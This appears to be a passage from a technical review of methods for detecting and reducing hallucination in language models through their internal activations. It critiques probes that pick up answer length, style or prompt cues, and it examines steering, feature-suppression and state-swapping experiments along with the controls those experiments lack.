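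The probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly by learning that hallucinated answers are full sentences with extra details. It would do just as well if the passage were unrelated to the answers. In ordinary use, it would flag long grounded answers and miss short hallucinated ones. A measure of distance between the two groups' activations could fail in the same way, because two-word and twenty-word answers produce different sets of activation vectors whether or not the passage supports them.

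With existing test sets such as HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote only the wrong answers, a probe may detect how an answer was written rather than whether it is grounded. The simplest check is to remove the context and see whether the probe still works.

### The answer-only audit

Magata and Shimomura (2026), in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, carried out this check. They used two kinds of internal features. One was the logit-lens trajectory, which tracks how the next-token prediction changes when it is read off at successive layers. The other was hidden-state dynamics, meaning how the hidden state itself changes. They recorded these features by teacher forcing in three conditions:

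- the answer alone
- the question and the answer
- the question, the context and the answer

A probe should do much worse when the context is missing if it compares answers with the context, but about as well in all three conditions if it responds to wording.

Two controls tested for mistakes in the procedure. A label-shuffle control assigns the labels at random, so a probe that still scores well must be exploiting a fault such as overlap between training and test data. The hash-answer control presumably replaced each answer with a hash, a meaningless code computed from the text, which kept the answers distinct but removed their words. Magata and Shimomura conclude from these controls that the answer-only signal came from the natural sequence of words in the answers, not from a simple leak.

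They measured performance with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each hallucinated answer, going down the detector's ranking. In the earlier AUROC example, the ranking from the highest score down was hallucinated, hallucinated, grounded, hallucinated, grounded. Precision is 1 at the first hallucinated answer, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, which averages to 0.92. On a large test set, guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of hallucinated answers, so the baseline varies between datasets, whereas the AUROC baseline is always 0.5.

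The main test used *PHANTOM*, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents. With the question, context and answer, a probe on hidden-state dynamics reached an AUPRC of 0.97. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. If $b$ is the baseline, that share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\text{answer only}} - b}{\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\text{question, context, answer}} - b}.$$

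PHANTOM pairs hallucinated answers with grounded ones, so the baseline AUPRC $b$ should be about 0.5. The full probe is then 0.47 above the baseline. The answer alone accounts for 80.6% of that gain, or 0.38, which implies an answer-only AUPRC of about 0.88. The question and context together add the remaining 0.09.

This does not mean that the full probe gets 80.6% of its performance from style. Even if one probe checked every answer properly against the context, another could reach a similar score from length alone if the wrong answers happened to be longer. The audit shows that a high score on PHANTOM is weak evidence of grounding, but it does not show that the full probe ignores the context. Even without a passage or any difference in style, a model may recognize a claim as implausible or false from its parametric knowledge.

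Results on two other test sets fit the idea that how the answers were written matters. For one, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash received each question, context and correct answer and wrote a wrong answer of a specified type. The answer alone did nearly as well as the question, context and answer together. For the other, TruthfulQA, people wrote both the true and false answers, which are short. The answer-only signal was much weaker there, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. Marín's measurements of the angle between question and answer were also close to chance on TruthfulQA. Because TruthfulQA's questions have no context, results on it can show that a stylistic cue is weak, but not that a probe detects grounding.

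### What distinguishes the answers in PHANTOM

Answer length is one likely cue. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the grounded ones 35.0. A quarter of the grounded answers had at most two words, while no hallucinated answer had fewer than 28. The reported medians and quartiles imply that a detector using only word count would have an AUROC of at least about 0.69.

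The same model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote both kinds of answer, but their styles may still differ because it was instructed to answer correctly in one case and to invent something in the other.

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of each answer's three-word sequences that appeared in the context. The median was 0.34 for hallucinated answers and 0.55 for grounded ones, but the grounded answers formed two groups. Some were nearly verbatim quotations, and others were loose paraphrases that shared even less with the context than most hallucinated answers. The lowest quarter of grounded answers scored 0.15 or less, compared with 0.24 or less for the lowest quarter of hallucinated answers.

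PHANTOM's hallucinated answers share less wording with the context than its quoted grounded answers do, but more than many of the paraphrased ones. A researcher who collected mostly quotations as grounded answers could therefore find that hallucinated answers are further from the prompt, while mostly paraphrases could give the opposite result.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how strongly the way wrong answers are made can affect a distance-based score. Its detector scores finished texts, not activations. The score combines the distance between the answer and the documents, measured with a sentence encoder, with two other scores for lack of support. In one test set, Sinha made wrong answers by swapping answers between questions on similar topics. These averaged 0.493, while correct answers averaged 0.110, and the two groups did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332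 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for correct ones. With a threshold that caught about 95% of hallucinated answers, the detector wrongly flagged none of the correct answers in the swapped set and all of them in HaluEval.

So a measure can work perfectly on answers that belong to a different question and still be useless for an answer such as "Six notebooks." The HaluEval task was possible, since OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, when asked to judge the answers, wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct ones, although it also caught fewer of the hallucinated ones (67%).

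### The PARALLAX comparison

*PARALLAX* covers many more detectors, comparing 22 methods on six datasets and twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with every method. The methods include trained probes, measures of how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers, token uncertainty, and asking the model whether its answer is true.

The datasets fall into two groups. In HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal set, the prompts contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, a more serious leak than ordinary teacher forcing. HaluBench and RAGTruth supplied answers that models had written freely. The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

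| | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT: probe on changes between upper layers | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA: Azaria and Mitchell's probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI: probe trained on several sampled answers | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT: contradictions between sampled answers | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Word similarity to the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.77 | – |

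The word-similarity baseline uses no activations, yet it beats every probe in the table on HaluEval. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 with the supplied answers to 0.62 with answers the model generated itself. This drop is the most direct evidence in the comparison that supplied answers make detection look easier than it is.

However, the baseline is a less fair control than an answer-only probe because it uses the reference answer, and correct answers copied from the reference will resemble it. A probe with the same AUROC as the baseline may also be using different information, so equal scores do not prove that the probe responds only to wording.

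The answer pairs in MedHallu, a set of medical questions, are flawed because GPT-4 wrote them with the reference answer visible in the prompt. Two methods that rely on supplied answers separated the pairs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. According to PARALLAX, one of these methods had learned a direction that reflects agreement between texts, not hallucination. But word similarity reached only 0.71 on MedHallu, so shared words alone cannot explain a perfect score.

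PARALLAX identifies DRIFT and SAPLMA as the methods that remained reliable on HaluBench, where both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. HaMI also did well for Llama-3.3-70B. Overall, several trained probes worked, but most methods without labels did not. This result may partly depend on wording, since word similarity had an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench. PARALLAX reports an AUROC of about 0.50 for word similarity on the freely written datasets.

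Both surviving probes failed on RAGTruth. PARALLAX concludes that no method works there and gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57, although its results include 0.39 and 0.78. Rathmayr and colleagues also obtained AUROCs of almost 0.9 on the same benchmark with observer models, which conflicts with that conclusion.

PARALLAX's small training set is a likely reason. It used 500 RAGTruth responses, about 400 of them available for training, while DRIFT processes 49,164 numbers per response. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, and their best probes scored 0.73 to 0.80 in a preliminary comparison that used only 5,000. Those scores fell to between 0.63 and 0.70 when the probes read a single token near the end instead of averaging over the response, and SAPLMA also reads a single token. PARALLAX is therefore better evidence that small training sets are not enough for RAGTruth than that the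 hidden states lack a signal.

RAGTruth also doesn't test whether these twelve models show signs of their own hallucinations. Its human-labeled responses were freely written, but by six models from 2023, none of which is among the twelve.

### Answer length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length can rival elaborate detectors even when models write their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets, including SQuAD without its passages. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets, with five example answers in each prompt:

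| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about tokens (perplexity) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Variety of meanings among sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Variety of hidden states among sampled answers (EigenScore) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length among sampled answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

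For Mistral-7B, average length did better than EigenScore and nearly as well as semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, variation in length matched EigenScore. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so this measure of hidden states may mostly measure length indirectly.

Labels based on text overlap can make the problem worse. Many studies count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer is below 0.3. A long answer to a short question has low overlap even if it is correct, and answers over 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold. A detector that responds to length can therefore predict these labels. When Mistral-7B answered questions from one dataset without examples in the prompt, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.87 with ROUGE labels and 0.67 with GPT-4o-mini's labels.

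Length can also be a legitimate warning sign, because a longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with two claims has about a 10% chance of including at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with twenty has a 64% chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a dataset in which the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray reports by models that describe images, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.84, and adding three other features raised it only to 0.86.

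A user who wants a warning about errors may not care if the detector is responding to the answer's length. But such a detector shows only that longer answers contain more errors, not how hallucinated answers differ from grounded ones inside the model.

### How length could distort prompt–response distances

How response length affects a distance depends on how the distance is calculated. Suppose the response tokens differ from the prompt tokens by half a standard deviation along one coordinate. With 10 independent response tokens, this shift is about 1.6 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.057 and a score $1-p$ of 0.94. With 40 tokens, the same shift is 3.2 standard errors, and the score is 0.999. This is why the bootstrap score of Oblovatny and colleagues depends partly on length. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer, they will tend to score as further from the prompt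 even if their individual tokens are no further away.

The biased version of the raw MMD has the opposite problem, because it includes the comparison of each token with itself. Suppose the prompt has 258 tokens, two different tokens have an average similarity of 0.37, and the response follows exactly the same distribution as the prompt. The biased estimate then averages

$$(1-0.37)\left(\frac{1}{258}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

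for a response of $n$ tokens. That is 0.065 for 10 tokens and 0.018 for 40, although the true distance is zero in both cases. Longer hallucinated answers would now look closer to the prompt. The unbiased estimate avoids this shift in the average.

Answer length can also change what the vectors contain, even when the answers are equally grounded. Tokens late in a long answer can attend to many earlier answer tokens, so their vectors may reflect the passage less. In a two-word answer, every token comes soon after the prompt and may name something in the passage.

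### Cues in the prompt

An audit that looks only at answers cannot detect a shortcut in the prompt. In RAGTruth, the type of task is such a shortcut because hallucination rates differ between tasks. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 86% for business descriptions, 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tests a rule that labels every business description as hallucinated and everything else as grounded. The rule's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified the business task perfectly, so a detector that uses activations could easily use this shortcut.

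Similar cues can occur within one task. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) examined probes that predict errors before the model answers. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can score well by recognizing history questions, without detecting whether the model knows a particular answer. Seo and colleagues found that existing methods relied heavily on such cues. Their questions came without passages, but a probe for grounding could likewise learn to recognize long passages.

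### Changing the context

Comparisons of finished answers change the answer text along with its label. An experiment can instead keep the question and change the context. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, did this with six Llama, Falcon and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They describe the contexts as relevant, seemingly relevant and misleading, but grouped them into two series. GPT-4o wrote the snippets, and people checked and revised them:

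- The relevant series mixed mostly accurate information with a few plausible but subtly wrong statements.
- The irrelevant series contained misleading or distracting material.

For each TruthfulQA question, the researchers started without context and added one snippet in each of 15 rounds. They used $1-\cos(h_t,h_0)$ to measure how far the last hidden state after $t$ snippets, $h_t$, had moved from the state without context, $h_0$. They also tracked changes in attention.

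The reported hallucination rate rose in both series. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 86% in the first round to 92% in the last with relevant snippets, and from 94% to 100% with irrelevant ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that hallucination and internal drift grow together and level off after five to seven rounds. Their measurements of the hidden state do not show this consistently:

| | Relevant, round 1 | Relevant, round 15 | Irrelevant, round 1 | Irrelevant, round 15 |
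|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Drift increased in only six of the twelve cases. Drift halved for Qwen2.5-1.5B with irrelevant snippets, while the hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%.

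Wei and colleagues also suggest that attention "locks" once one of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, settles at about 0.69, close to its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693). To compare attention over a short prompt with attention over a long one, they filled the short prompt's missing positions with values near zero. As the prompt grows, more attention can fall on positions that the short prompt did not have, which pushes the divergence toward its maximum whether or not the model hallucinates.

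The hallucination rates are doubtful too. From the seventh round on, all six models had exactly the same average similarity to the reference answers (0.8228 in the relevant series and 0.8119 in the irrelevant one). This is unlikely if the models gave different answers. It could happen if the scored text included the snippets, and the snippets could then raise the hallucination rate. Even with correct scoring, the labels would reflect whether an answer is true, so a model that faithfully repeats a false snippet would be counted as hallucinating, although its answer is grounded in the sense used here.

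The results therefore show that adding context changes the hidden state, but they provide little evidence about grounding. A more informative experiment would keep the answer fixed as well. For example, one version of the museum passage could mention two notebooks and another could mention six, and the researcher could pair each version with the answers "Two notebooks" and "Six notebooks." Each answer is then grounded with one passage and hallucinated with the other. A probe that uses only the answer or only the passage must have an AUROC of 0.5, so a probe that does better must be using the relationship between them.

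The same design could test distance directly by measuring whether the vectors of "Two notebooks" move away from the passage when the passage stops supporting those words. Comparing finished answers cannot show this, because the two groups of texts may have differed before the model processed any context. CH-Wang and colleagues' edited dialogue sources, described earlier, come close to this design.

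### Controls for a sound study

A study of activations and grounding needs several controls, since each of them rules out a different explanation:

- **The model's own answers.** The main test should use answers that the model under study wrote in ordinary use, with human labels for support. For newer models, this means collecting and labeling new answers.

- **Matched length and style.** Researchers can compare hallucinated and grounded answers of similar length. On RAGTruth, length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses only within ten length groups, their best probe fell just from 0.894 to 0.881. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 within four length groups. Style is harder to match, but both kinds of answer should at least come from the same model under the same instructions.

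- **Answer-only and prompt-only baselines.** The same type of probe should be trained on each part separately, with the same examples. A distance needs a prompt, so its equivalent baseline is to pair every answer with an unrelated passage of similar length. If hallucinated answers are still further away, or still closer, the difference lies in the answers.

- **Swapped contexts.** The changes should be small enough to keep the topic and wording nearly the same. Otherwise a detector can succeed by noticing a mismatch of topic, as in Sinha's test with swapped answers. After a swap, the fixed answer may also contain words that the model would be unlikely to choose, so the study should check whether activations add anything to token probabilities.

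- **Heads and layers chosen on separate data.** Holding out some answers from the same dataset protects against chance, but not against a shortcut that all its answers share. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. For distances, researchers should also report the direction of the difference in every head, including those they did not select.

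## Does changing the activations change how often the model hallucinates?

A probe can predict hallucinations from something that does not cause them. Suppose a model makes more mistakes with passages that contain many dates. Its hidden states will probably reflect the number of dates, and a probe could use this to predict mistakes. But erasing the number from the hidden states would not make the dates harder to confuse. To find out whether a difference in the activations contributes to hallucination, researchers have to change the activations and examine what the model then writes.

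*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports that one direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, separated hallucinated from correct outputs with about 80% accuracy. But removing this direction while the model was writing did not prevent hallucination, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps.

### Three kinds of intervention

**Adding a direction.** Researchers average the hidden states for two kinds of output and subtract one average from the other to get a vector $v$. While the model writes, they replace each hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer with

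$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v .$$

If the average is (3, 1) for hallucinated outputs and (1, 2) for grounded ones, then $v$ = (2, −1). With $\alpha = -0.5$, a hidden state at (3, 1) moves to (2, 1.5), halfway to the grounded average. The Gemma-2 experiment described earlier added a probe's direction in this way, and the change that reduced hallucination also made the summaries very repetitive.

To suppress a feature or component, such as an attention head, researchers set its contribution to zero or to its average over many texts. Using the average disrupts the later layers less because they still receive a typical input.

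In activation patching, researchers run the model twice and replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Ruscio and Thompson used this method to copy states between prompt formats. Their edits to answer selection instead raised the score of the right answer directly.

Any large change to the activations can change what a model writes, so each method needs a control of similar size, such as a random direction, random features or a state from an unrelated run. Researchers also have to check whether the text is still fluent and whether the model still answers correctly the questions it got right before, because a model that writes almost nothing will rarely hallucinate.

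Experiments that change a model's activations should measure hallucination in the text it then writes, not just in the activations. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) moved the hidden states of correct answers towards the average for hallucinated ones. As they describe the procedure, they then measured the probability of hallucination with a classifier trained on the same two groups of states. That probability should rise almost automatically as the states approach the hallucinated group, even if the model would still write the same answer.

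### Suppressing features of the source text

A hidden state combines many pieces of information, and setting one of its numbers to zero could disturb several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that separates the pieces. It approximates a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b},$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero or a positive number that measures how active the feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so only a few features are active for any one token. If a hidden state is $3\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\mathbf{d}_7 + \mathbf{b}$, suppressing feature 7 leaves $3\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{b}$.

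In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer to study an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2B. The model summarized 1,006 articles, and a separate model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers recorded every feature's highest activation over each article's tokens and trained a linear regression to predict the summary's score from these values.

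The regression predicted scores best at layer 11, where it explained 27% of the variation in scores for articles it had not been trained on. It also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score would be above or below the median.

These activations come from before the model wrote anything, so the predictions cannot depend on the style or length of the summary. They could still depend on the kind of article, since some articles are harder to summarize than others. The method also did poorly on CoQA's questions about passages, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54, depending on the layer, compared with 0.66 for a simple measure of word similarity.

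Suresh and colleagues then suppressed the ten features at layer 11 that mattered most to the regression. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that the rest of the hidden state stayed the same. For the 252 articles with the most hallucinated summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

This drop is hard to interpret without a control. The researchers chose these articles because their summaries had scored badly, and an average of 0.91 could not get much worse. Almost any change that made the model write a different summary might have lowered the average. The paper reports no test with ten random features and no result for the other 754 articles, whose summaries could have become less faithful.

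It does not measure fluency or completeness either, and its published examples are mixed. In one, the original summary invented a completion date for a review of care homes in Wales, and the new one only said what the review was about. In another, a vague moral about staying positive became a specific account of a boy's illness. The HHEM score fell by 0.74 in that case, even though the researchers' notes criticize the original for leaving things out, not for inventing anything. The score therefore reflects more than unsupported claims.

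Suresh and colleagues suggest that hallucinations arise when an unclear input activates meaningful but irrelevant features. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, shuffling the words of a text raised the average number of active features at layer 9 from 68 to 149. But they counted features with an autoencoder they had trained on ordinary text, and it may need more features for shuffled text simply because such text is unfamiliar. The summary experiment relied on which features were active, not how many, so it does not directly test this explanation.

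### Swapping states between correct and hallucinated runs

Comparing different outputs for the same prompt controls for differences between prompts. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts and sampled 20 continuations of each. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and with a wrong one 17 times. The prompts had no source passage, so the experiment concerns truth, not grounding.

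For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two hallucinated continuations. Akarlar used eight of these for the swaps, with three trials each, which gave 24 trials for each layer and each direction of swap. The procedure was:

1. Record the hidden states of correct and hallucinated runs for the same prompt.
2. In a run of one kind, replace the hidden state of the latest token at one layer with the state from a run of the other kind.
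3. Let the model continue, and check whether the output is now correct or hallucinated.

Swaps just after the first generated token gave these results:

| | Best layer | Average of 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated state put into a correct run: output becomes hallucinated | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct state put into a hallucinated run: output becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination resembles a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. Akarlar compared the correction rate with three controls. Swapping in a state from a correct run of a different prompt produced a correct output in 12.5% of trials, as did swapping in a state from another hallucinated run of the same prompt. Resampling without a swap did so in 10.4%.

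The best correction rate, 33.3%, is significantly above 10.4% in a single test, but it is the highest of 28 layers. If every layer had a true rate of 16%, the rates measured over 24 trials per layer would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 6.5 points, so there is no clear evidence that the best layer differs from the others.

The paper also gives four different rates for the same measurement, correction at layer 20 just after the first token: 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. Akarlar infers that escaping a hallucination takes sustained intervention, because correction rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the swap continued over four steps instead of one. But the four rates for the one-step swap vary by at least as much.

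The baseline may also be too low. In the original samples, the model's outputs were correct 32% of the time across the 27 prompts, and an average of 16% of the time even on the eight prompts with the fewest correct outputs. The swaps' average correction rate of 16.0% could therefore mean that they corrected nothing.

The opposite swap had no matching control. The same 27 prompts led to hallucinated outputs 55% of the time without any intervention, so any disturbance that made the model generate its next words again might have turned some correct runs into hallucinated ones. The asymmetry may therefore largely reflect prompts that already favoured wrong answers. Copying a state from one correct run into another would test this.

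The study did not score fluency. At the layer with the best correction rate, 12.5% of outputs were neither clearly correct nor clearly hallucinated.

Akarlar also predicted each prompt's hallucination rate from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The correlation was 0.78 across all 61 prompts. Within the three largest categories, it was −0.05 for invented names, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual questions, none of them statistically significant. The predictions may therefore have relied mainly on the type of prompt. The predictions from article features in Gemma 2B could too.

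### Rotating hidden states towards the context

An intervention can also test the distance hypothesis directly. If the hidden states of hallucinated outputs have moved away from the context, moving them back might make the outputs more accurate. Du, Zhan and Yang (2026) tried this in *ROT* with models that process both images and text. The context was an image, and a hallucination was a described object that was not in the image.

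They first examined 3,000 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each generated token, they computed an attention-weighted average of the hidden states of the earlier text tokens, and another for the image tokens. They then measured the cosine similarity between the generated token's hidden state and each average. Hallucinated tokens were less similar to both. In one description, the token for an invented bench had a similarity of 0.41 to the text and 0.24 to the image. In a corrected version, the token for a real fence had a similarity of 0.54 to the text and 0.36 to the image.

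This fits the finding that hallucinated answers lie further from the prompt. However, the instruction was only "Please describe this image in detail", so the text context was mostly what the model had already written in its description. The comparison may also partly reflect word type, because hallucinated tokens were always names of objects. If the other group included words such as "the" and "is", the two groups would differ even without hallucination.

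The intervention, called ROT, adds the two shortfalls in similarity:

$$E = (1 - S_T) + (1 - S_V),$$

where $S_T$ and $S_V$ are the similarities to the text and the image. For the bench, $E$ is 0.59 + 0.76 = 1.35, and for the fence it is 1.10. When $E$ reaches a threshold at one of layers 6 to 26, ROT rotates the hidden state towards a mixture of the text and image averages without changing its length. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, each rotation covers 6.2% of the angle, so a state 60° from the target moves 3.7° closer. In the layers after that, ROT mixes each hidden state with the one from the layer below, which the researchers call smoothing.

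The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including versions with only one of the two steps. The top row gives the percentage of sentences that mention an absent object, and the bottom row gives the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent.

| | No intervention | Smoothing only | Rotation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 54.4 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 33.0 |
| Objects | 15.7 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

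Smoothing alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement in sentences, although it does not move the hidden state towards the context. Rotation mattered more for the share of objects. But Du and colleagues report no control that rotates the state by the same angle in a random direction, so it is unclear how much the direction contributed.

The sentence rate also fell in the other three models, from 41.4% to 30.8% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 24.2% to 21.4% in Qwen2-VL-7B, and from 43.6% to 30.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each model.

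ROT did not seem to reduce correct content in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's descriptions mentioned 75.6% of real objects with ROT and 75.2% without it, and were slightly longer on average with ROT. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects rose from 85.5% to 86.6%.

Fluency is a greater concern, because the paper gives no score for it and some of its example outputs become repetitive. One short description of a skateboarder uses the phrase "in the air" three times, though the original never uses it. Measuring length and coverage of real objects would not reveal this repetition. If repeated mentions count separately, naming the same real object several times would also lower the percentage of mentions that refer to absent objects. The paper calls the method efficient but reports no running times.

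### Side effects on creativity

Components that contribute to hallucination may also be useful. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for components of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to both hallucination and creativity. They replaced the output of one component at a time, either an attention head or a quarter of a feed-forward layer, with its average and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then selected the ten components in each model whose replacement reduced creativity most.

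They then removed each of these components while the model answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Neither test supplied a passage, so a hallucination here was a wrong answer from memory. Several of the removals raised accuracy much more than removing 200 random components one at a time did. These random removals are a stronger control than the other studies used. But the main comparison covers only the components that stood out, so the typical effect of removing a creativity-linked component is unclear.

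General fluency hardly changed. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.50 to 6.51 for Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 for Llama. Answers also stayed about the same length. Creativity did decline, because the researchers had chosen components that affect it.

Glazer and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for creative stories and for plain stories separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA and a story's "surprise" score, which measures how much the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences.

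| | Away from creativity | No change | Towards creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, accuracy | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama, surprise | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Qwen, accuracy | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, surprise | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The paper does not report accuracy after an equally strong push in a random direction. Such a push might also lower accuracy by damaging the model's processing in general, but that kind of damage would not explain why accuracy rose when the researchers pushed the activations the opposite way.

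Part of the increase might come from the model giving answers in the expected form more often. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one, and some of the published corrections from the removal experiment are changes in form. When asked when a film would come out in Canada, Llama originally began to describe it as a 2018 film. After the researchers removed one component, it gave the release date. Other corrections clearly involve facts, such as a change from Venus to Mars as the planet with the largest volcano.

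The creativity direction also resembled the difference between wrong and correct answers, with a cosine of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. For comparison, the researchers used a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews. In Llama, its cosine with the other two was close to zero (−0.07 and −0.13), as expected for unrelated properties. In Qwen, the values were −0.46 and −0.39, so some of the similarity there may come from a broader difference in style.

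Pushing away from creativity also lowered both models' scores on two other tasks, inventing uses for common objects and listing unrelated words. Llama's score for inventing uses fell from 19.3 to 16.2. Reducing hallucination this way could therefore make a model worse at open-ended work. The experiments do not show whether it would make the model more faithful to a supplied text.
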